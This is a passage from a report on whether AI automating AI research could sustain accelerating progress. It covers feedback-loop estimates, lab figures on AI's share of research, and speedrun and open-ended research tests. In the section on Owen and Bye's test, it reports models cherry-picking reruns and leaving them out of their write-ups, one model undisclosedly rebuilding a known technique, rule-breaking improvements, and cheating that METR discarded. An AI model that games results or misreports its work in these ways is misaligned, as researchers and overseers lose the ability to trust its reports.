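1. The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.
2. The extra research effort that comes from more capable AI.
3. The extra capability that comes from more efficient algorithms.

One estimate of the return to research assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, based on a 2024 study of pretraining. It assumes that research effort also triples, since staff and chips have each grown at roughly that rate. The return is then 1, meaning that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency.

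The third factor comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI gives each model a single score. Models trained with twice the compute score about 4.5 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by the same amount.

They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining quantity, the extra research effort, so they calculate how large it would have to be. If one doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, those points must roughly double the research effort to produce the next doubling, or increase it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

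For comparison, they look at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. There was then no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency produces only a little over half of the next doubling.

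The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. It comes from staff estimating their own productivity, and a faster engineer doesn't speed up research as a whole by the same factor. The staff were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. All this suggests the true figure is below 9%.

However, the effect may have increased recently, which an average over 16 points wouldn't show. If the first eight points had made staff 1.5 times as productive and the rest of the gain had come from the next eight, the recent figure would be about 13% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also made this calculation before METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

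The 15% is no more certain than the 9%, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The table repeats the calculation with other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
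| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| Pretraining, the estimate they use | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| All stages of development, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9% per point would be enough. There is a good argument for the higher figure, since much recent progress has come from stages after pretraining. But research effort may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If research effort now grows fivefold a year while efficiency still triples, the requirement rises to about 23% per point.

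Another way to estimate the missing factor avoids asking people how productive they feel. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if a laboratory spends its money efficiently, the factor equals the share of its research budget spent on running AI models, multiplied by a measure of how much a model's quality matters relative to the number of copies. A 2023 study implies that this measure is between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold. At 0.15, spending the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough.

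No laboratory has published this share, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low. If it were a fifth, the loop would have 20% to 40% of the strength it needs. This estimate is also weak evidence, because the 2023 study is old and didn't measure how much improved models help with research. But it suggests that the loop is further from sustaining itself than the fourfold productivity figure implies.

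### Why Naam finds a larger gap

Naam concludes that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, but 15% divided by 9% is less than two. Much of this difference could come from the estimate of how much AI speeds up research.

In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, not four times. With that range, Cunningham and colleagues would have found that the loop needs to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's estimate. The survey figures are also self-reported, and they may be too low for Anthropic because many of the workers were not at a leading laboratory.

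Naam gives more weight to how much AI can do alone. In OpenAI's internal data, models working without help reached an 80% success rate only on research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. This is good reason to doubt that AI is close to doing research autonomously, but models that need frequent help can still make researchers much more productive. Whether acceleration sustains itself depends on the total gain in research, including what people achieve with AI's help.

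He also expects diminishing returns at every step of the loop. If he assumes a lower return to research than Cunningham and colleagues do, the gap would be even wider. With a return of 0.5 instead of 1, the rest of the loop would need to be twice as strong.

### Returns to research when AI does all of it

Eth and Davidson's estimates in their Forethought report are for a different situation, in which AI has already taken over all AI research. They ask how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, a question Davidson calls crucial. This number is r. In their examples, r settles at 0.63 if each doubling of software takes three times as many papers as the last, and at 1.7 if each takes one and a half times as many.

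If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. This r is the same as the return to research in Cunningham and colleagues' model, which they set at 1. Their figure would therefore put fully automated research at the threshold, even though they find today's feedback too weak.

Eth and Davidson's range for r includes values above and below 1, and Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that software alone could sustain the acceleration.

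The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they estimated an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because progress can still accelerate under those conditions, as it does in the growth model's right-hand column, where the direct elasticity was only 0.25.

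A more basic objection is that extra copies of an AI system may not substitute for a better system. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who helped create OpenAI's early GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power produces on tasks AI can do, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If most gains are in efficiency, a laboratory may get an enormous amount of routine research and still lack the ideas it needs.

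In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam finds some evidence for this. He says that in existing experiments, adding agents helps to solve many problems faster but does much less to solve harder ones. He acknowledges that the data are limited and that the returns could improve.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

A shortage of chips for experiments would hold back automated researchers more if extra researchers can't easily make up for missing chips. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When the price of chips rises 1% relative to the cost of researchers, a laboratory uses 2% fewer chips per researcher if the elasticity is 2, but only 0.5% fewer if it is 0.5.

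Suppose researchers and chips start out equally important, and AI increases the number of researchers 100-fold while the number of chips stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, total research rises about 30-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it almost doubles, and even an infinite number of researchers would only double it.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025 from changes in the relative price of researchers and computing power, and got opposite results from two versions of their model. In the first, researchers can replace chips fairly easily. The second accounts for the possibility that experiments may have to grow along with the largest models, and in it researchers can hardly replace chips at all. The paper Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with Cunningham calls these findings inconclusive.

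Which version is closer to the truth depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models, and this may vary between discoveries. For example, a new network design may look promising in a small model but fail in a large one.

### Methods that work only at scale

A related problem affects every estimate that uses past algorithmic progress. Some methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones, so their measured benefit partly reflects the growth in computing power.

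Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute of 10, raising efficiency from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising efficiency further has no effect until the laboratory gets more chips. In this case, automated research would bring a large leap in capability, but progress would then stop, however good the new ideas were.

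Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that such methods make an explosion less likely but thinks the effect is small because of how companies probably measure progress. If a company waits until its training runs have grown 1,000-fold before measuring a method's benefit, the growth in computing power greatly inflates the result. If it instead compares each new model with the last one, the result is inflated much less, because computing power has grown only a little between them.

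In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 1 unit of computing power in 2025. In 2026, it trains a better one with 3 units, and the old algorithms would have needed 10 units to match it. The company concludes that its algorithms have become 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of the larger run, it should train a model with the new algorithms and only 1 unit. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 units to match that smaller model, the new ones are really 2.5 times as efficient.

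This correction may be small compared with the uncertainty in the data, but it could matter near the threshold. In Davidson's example, it reduces the growth rate of efficiency, and therefore r, by about a quarter. An apparent r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, below the threshold. A correction of the same size to the tenfold estimate of yearly progress would raise the requirement in Cunningham and colleagues' model from 7% per index point to nearly 10%, slightly above the 9% they found.

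Past progress may also have depended on scale because laboratories were looking for methods that suited their growing supply of chips. If they expected no more chips, they might look instead for methods that work well in small training runs, as many university researchers already do. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale dependence can support a plausible argument for or against an explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

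### Feedback through chips and money

The software loop doesn't have to reach the threshold by itself. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for the chips and data that make the next model more capable. AI can also help design better chips. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6, and extra revenue adds 0.3 through larger training runs and 0.2 through more experiments, the total is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

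In the model Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) present in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. This is best read as very rapid growth that some limit outside the model would eventually end.

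Forethought thinks the hardware loops are more likely than software to sustain an acceleration by themselves, with a probability of about 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for growth in chip production. These judgements assume that AI has automated the relevant work, including physical work in factories, so they are little help in predicting how soon such an acceleration could happen.

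Cunningham and colleagues leave these loops out of their calculation partly because they are slower. The loops also face obstacles that software improvements don't. Electricity or investment could run short, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But AI companies can already buy more chips as their revenue grows, without waiting for AI to transform the rest of the economy.

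### How laboratories could narrow the range

Most of the disagreement is about quantities that the leading laboratories could measure. They could publish how they split their research budgets among staff, experiments and running AI models. They could also train models of several sizes with old and new algorithms, which would show how much each improvement depends on scale.

It is harder to learn from past data whether researchers can replace computing power, because the two have grown together. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are the best way to get better evidence. A laboratory could randomly assign some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive and suggest giving some teams extra AI agents instead of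 extra people.

An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If they expect 10% more progress from either change alone but 100% more from both, a large supply of automated researchers wouldn't achieve much without more computing power. If twice as many researchers would be almost as good as doubling both, limited computing power would be much less of an obstacle. Managers may guess wrong, but even rough answers would help choose between Whitfill and Wu's two results.

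## What has been measured inside AI research

The leading laboratories now publish figures on how much of their research AI does, and these figures rose steeply in 2026. Anthropic's Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research in February and 26% in August. OpenAI's agents now run for several times as many hours as its researchers work. On most public measures, AI progress has not sped up nearly as much, and it is hard to tell how much of the speed-up came from AI.

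### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude's share of the company's merged code, meaning code that engineers have accepted into its shared software, was more than 80% in May. Before February 2025, that share was in the low single digits.

The share of code Claude writes does not measure how much it contributes to progress. If engineers write the same 100 lines a day as before and Claude adds 400, Claude's share is 80%, although nobody has handed over any work. The extra lines may not be useful, and someone still has to read them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic.

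The figure for research work is more informative. In September, Anthropic used its own models to rate pieces of its AI research by how much of the work Claude did. "Leading" means that Claude runs the work while people supervise. According to Naam, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks but completed none fully autonomously. If the models overrate Claude's part, the 26% figure for work it led is too high, though a bias that stayed the same from month to month couldn't explain the rise from under 1%.

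The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, before June, the research organisation's agents ran for less time in total than its people worked. By mid-August, the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours for every day of human work. The figure has since reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's later data.

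An hour of an agent's time may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's, so OpenAI also estimates how often agents succeed. The November edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these success rates for agents working without help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate roughly doubled, or more, in seven months. But OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The table understates the gain if researchers gave agents harder work as the models improved, and overstates it if they learned to avoid the tasks that agents do badly.

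Success also depends on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of tasks that involved launching them. They succeeded at 25% of tasks involving code that runs finished models, and 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models. The last figure is directly relevant to compounding, because a model can improve its successor by building training environments.

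Agents still complete only short tasks reliably. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the task length for 80% success at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, close to his earlier figure, and about nine minutes for Google. Benchmark-based forecasts give lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times its benchmark tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer would need, which can be up to ten times as long as a specialist would take. Naam attributes the remaining threefold to fourfold gap to real work being messier than tasks a computer can mark.

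The 80% standard matters most when nobody checks the work, because a chain of ten steps, each 80% reliable, succeeds only 11% of the time. An agent that completes a three-hour task on almost half its attempts is still very useful to a researcher who can quickly check the result.

People also still supply most of the ideas. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's post-training and safety specialists credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining specialists said they had worked out some solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still the better judge of which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

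OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents get as much done as 100 people without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is within the 1.4 to 2 range from METR's survey of technical workers, and well below the fourfold and twelvefold gains that Anthropic's staff reported.

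All of these are opinions. METR (2026) says the ideal study would compare researchers with and without AI, but that it is very difficult to get an accurate answer from one.

### Small problems with a clear score

Karpathy's autoresearch experiment shows why agents do well when each test takes little time and compute. The agent edits the program that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts new text. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise discards it, according to *AI Agents Auto-Optimize Nanochat LLM Training on One GPU*.

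By the usual account, the agent tried about 700 changes, kept about 20 and gained about 11%. Only about 3% of its ideas worked, but 700 five-minute trials take just 58 hours. If each trial needed a month-long training run, running them one after another would take 58 years.

People and AI agents both compete in the nanoGPT speedrun, so their results can be compared. The goal is to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible, and a public leaderboard records each improvement. By April 2026, it credited four recent improvements to AI agents, according to METR (2026). Methods developed for the speedrun can also be useful for large models. Muon, a training method that people developed for it, was later used to train the much larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

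The AI company Prime Intellect ran 153 attempts with 18 models on a version that counts training steps instead of time. Each agent started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. The best human entry needed 2,600, so a result of 2,945 would close half the gap. The table gives four results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Days of agent time |
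|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 gained as much on the first day as it did in the week that followed. Its progress slowed sharply but didn't stop, so, at least on this problem, a strong model takes longer to run out of improvements than the single-leap view suggests. But none of the four reached the human record, and the runs differed in length and in the software around the model.

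The models may also have drawn some of their answers from training data, which METR warns may already contain ideas for the speedrun from public code or papers. The winning changes were mostly to the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the weights, and people had long been publishing such improvements. A newer model's training data may include more of them.

In an earlier Prime Intellect experiment, agents using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 runs in two weeks and beat the human record. PulseAugur's *AI agents set new records in nanoGPT training speedrun* says they were good at adjusting settings and recombining methods, but needed new human records to keep improving. People and agents seem to have taken turns, with people finding a new approach and agents then quickly exploiting it, as the apple-picking model would predict.

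A test on a different problem suggests that newer models need less of this help. The aim was to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible, starting from a program that took 1.98 seconds. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 improved on this program. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't, so the researchers gave them an easier starting point of 2.59 seconds. Specification gaming, a persistent problem in such tests, means scoring well in a way the task's designers didn't intend.

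### Research without a given path

Agents have done much worse when they had to decide what to try and whether the result was any good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished projects, without showing them the human papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

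MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) calls these tests shadow evaluations because the agents work on the same question as a human team. The answers weren't public, so the method avoids contamination. The judges knew the subject better than almost anyone, but they were comparing the agents' work with their own, and the tests covered only two projects.

Some failures of this kind come from the software around a model. MINT Research reports that two changes to how that software handled memory raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public version of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, from 13.3% to 38.3%. The old software threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. An agent on a long research project could easily have a similar fault.

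Success is easier to score in Owen and Bye's test, in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU hours to try to match the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. Sol did best, reaching 35% of that gain, or 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for slower training and removed improvements that broke the rules. Even the 15% seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

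Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best ones. If a method does nothing and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

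The newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had an advantage because their training cutoffs were later and they had evidently learned about the technique. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several experiments failed. In a separate run, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper. None of these models matched the original result.

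These follow-up runs may matter more to the question of compounding than the main test does. The models had the discovery in their weights or their context but still couldn't get its full benefit. On the single-leap view, most of the loss happens between a discovery and a later model's training data. Here the loss came afterwards, when the model had to make a known idea work. Human engineers can make up for this loss by building the technique into the training code themselves, but then the loop still depends on them.

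*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out whole research projects, concludes that computing power is not their bottleneck. It also warns against relying on an AI reviewer's scores alone.

However, Owen and Bye say recent models score far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own office. According to its *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

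### How fast AI itself is improving

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most widely used public measure of overall AI progress. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024.

A steady 14 points a year is already very fast. Cunningham and colleagues treat 4.5 points as equivalent to a doubling of training compute, so 14 points equal about three doublings, or nearly nine times as much compute every year. If AI were contributing enough to its own research to accelerate progress, the yearly gain would grow.

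The line did bend in 2024, but AI-written code can hardly have been the reason, because Claude was then writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code. Since that share took off, the line has stayed fairly straight. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's own version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. This is 17% faster than Epoch's 14 points, but the two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index, so the difference may not mean anything.

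Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) also found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in Google DeepMind's own work, though AI was starting to automate some parts of the research with people still involved. The result may not hold for Google's competitors. Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, calls the model a substantial advance for Google but sees no reason to use it instead of the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google's researchers mostly use Google's models, they may have had weaker help than researchers at those companies.

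The strongest evidence of acceleration is still METR's study of Anthropic, which found that the company's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the increase in speed. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

An increase of 1.7 times helps to reconcile two of Anthropic's positions, because it would be a large effect but less than a doubling. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Yet according to Naam, Anthropic says AI will soon double its pace.

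One of the weaknesses of METR's estimate, as Naam points out, is that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors for part of this period. If the best models gain 14 points a year and a company makes up an eight-point deficit in the same year, its models gain 22 points. That is almost 1.6 times the normal pace, even if the best models improve no faster than before.

Anthropic also spent much more. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Imas and Garicano think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, though their analysis doesn't determine how much AI contributed. Constant fourfold growth would explain only steady progress, so to explain an acceleration, spending or some other input must have started growing faster.

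A different measure does show a bend. In November, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models after pretraining, which measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The figure improved from GPT-5.3 onwards, and by GPT-6.2 it had improved a great deal.

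OpenAI's models became far more useful during those three flat years, so most of the progress must have come from later stages of training, which this measure misses. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test with.

Still, pretraining is also where some of OpenAI's specialists said Codex had helped with the ideas, so it would be a good place to look for signs that AI has started to speed up OpenAI's research. But this overlap doesn't show that Codex caused the improvement. OpenAI also had more computing power, and its researchers may have returned to a neglected problem.

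### Why the trend can stay steady

Research may be getting harder as quickly as AI makes researchers more productive, in which case AI could be contributing a great deal while the index still rises in a straight line. Suppose a laboratory's research output grows by 50% a year, but each 14-point gain on the index takes 50% more work than the last. The index then rises by 14 points every year. With constant output, the laboratory would have gained only 9.3 points in the second year and 6.2 in the third.

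Amdahl's law is another possible explanation, if AI has sped up only parts of the process. If half the work becomes 12 times as fast and the other half stays the same, the whole process becomes only 1.85 times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' effort, and says computing power may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks disappear.

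An episode at OpenAI fits this explanation. In August, new security rules restricted where researchers could run Astra, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% within a week. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed capacity to other models. They evidently had plenty of experiments waiting, as one would expect if chips were scarcer than ideas to test. But the figures don't measure how useful those experiments were.

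The shortage of chips on which agents can test their ideas may get worse. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Research also takes time to reach a released model. At OpenAI, agents overtook people in total working time only in June 2026, and Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research in February. If AI doubled the pace of research in June and a typical discovery took nine months to reach a released model, the index would stay on its old trend line until March 2027. Some such delay is certain, so the 2026 figures can't yet show the full effect of the agents researchers were using that autumn.

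Finally, the index may not show an acceleration even if one occurs. If the pace doubled for three months, the top score would be only 3.5 points above the previous trend line. The top score jumps whenever a company releases a strong model, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the index in November, which makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

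A model could also become much better at AI research while its average score stayed close to the trend, because an average can hide changes in individual skills. GPT-6 Astra topped the index in September with 166 points. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that it led on mathematics but not on software engineering.

Some measures are too imprecise to help. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete 71-hour tasks about half the time, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400. The length of task that models can complete has recently doubled roughly every four months, and at that rate the interval covers more than three years of progress. METR (2026) said it didn't consider any of these numbers robust, partly because it had to discard attempts in which the model cheated.

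### How to tell the explanations apart

These explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different results if a laboratory halves the number of agents on some of its teams for a few months.

| Why the index stays on trend | Effect of halving the agents | Another sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Research is getting harder | Those teams soon make less progress | Each further gain takes more work than the last |
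| Something else sets the pace | Hardly any change | Work piles up waiting for chips or human review |
| Discoveries take time to reach a model | Less progress, visible only in later models | Unreleased models are already above the trend |
| The index can't show the change | Less progress on other measures, little change on the index | Other measures speed up while the index stays straight |

The laboratory would have to choose the teams at random, because teams that volunteer to give up agents are probably the ones that benefit least from them. It would also have to judge progress by the improvements that go into the next model, because teams without agents would almost certainly run fewer experiments and write less code, whether or not the extra work had been useful.

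Existing data could answer part of the question. OpenAI says the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026. If the number of successful improvements rose just as fast while the pace of progress stayed the same, each improvement must have contributed less, which would suggest that research is getting harder. If the number of successful improvements stayed the same, the extra experiments weren't adding much. OpenAI hasn't published how many of the experiments led to a change in a model, and its computing power grew over the same period.

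Laboratories could test for delay by dating each improvement from when researchers found it instead of when the model came out, and by giving internal models the same tests as released ones. Zvi reports that OpenAI's next internal model has a clearly better log-perplexity than GPT-6.2. Faster research that hadn't yet reached the public would produce this result, but every laboratory's unreleased model should be somewhat better than its last released one, so it is more useful to check whether the gap is growing.

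A laboratory could check the index itself by retraining a small model every few months with its latest methods and measuring how much computing power the model needs to reach a fixed score. It would occasionally have to repeat the test at a larger scale to catch methods that work only at that scale.

Some of the missing evidence exists but hasn't been published. METR saw Anthropic's internal data, but Naam says Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling part. Nathan Calvin, whom Zvi quotes, strongly suspects this part includes figures like OpenAI's log-perplexity. Anthropic recently went public, and Zvi thinks securities rules may prevent it from releasing such figures before 14 December 2026.
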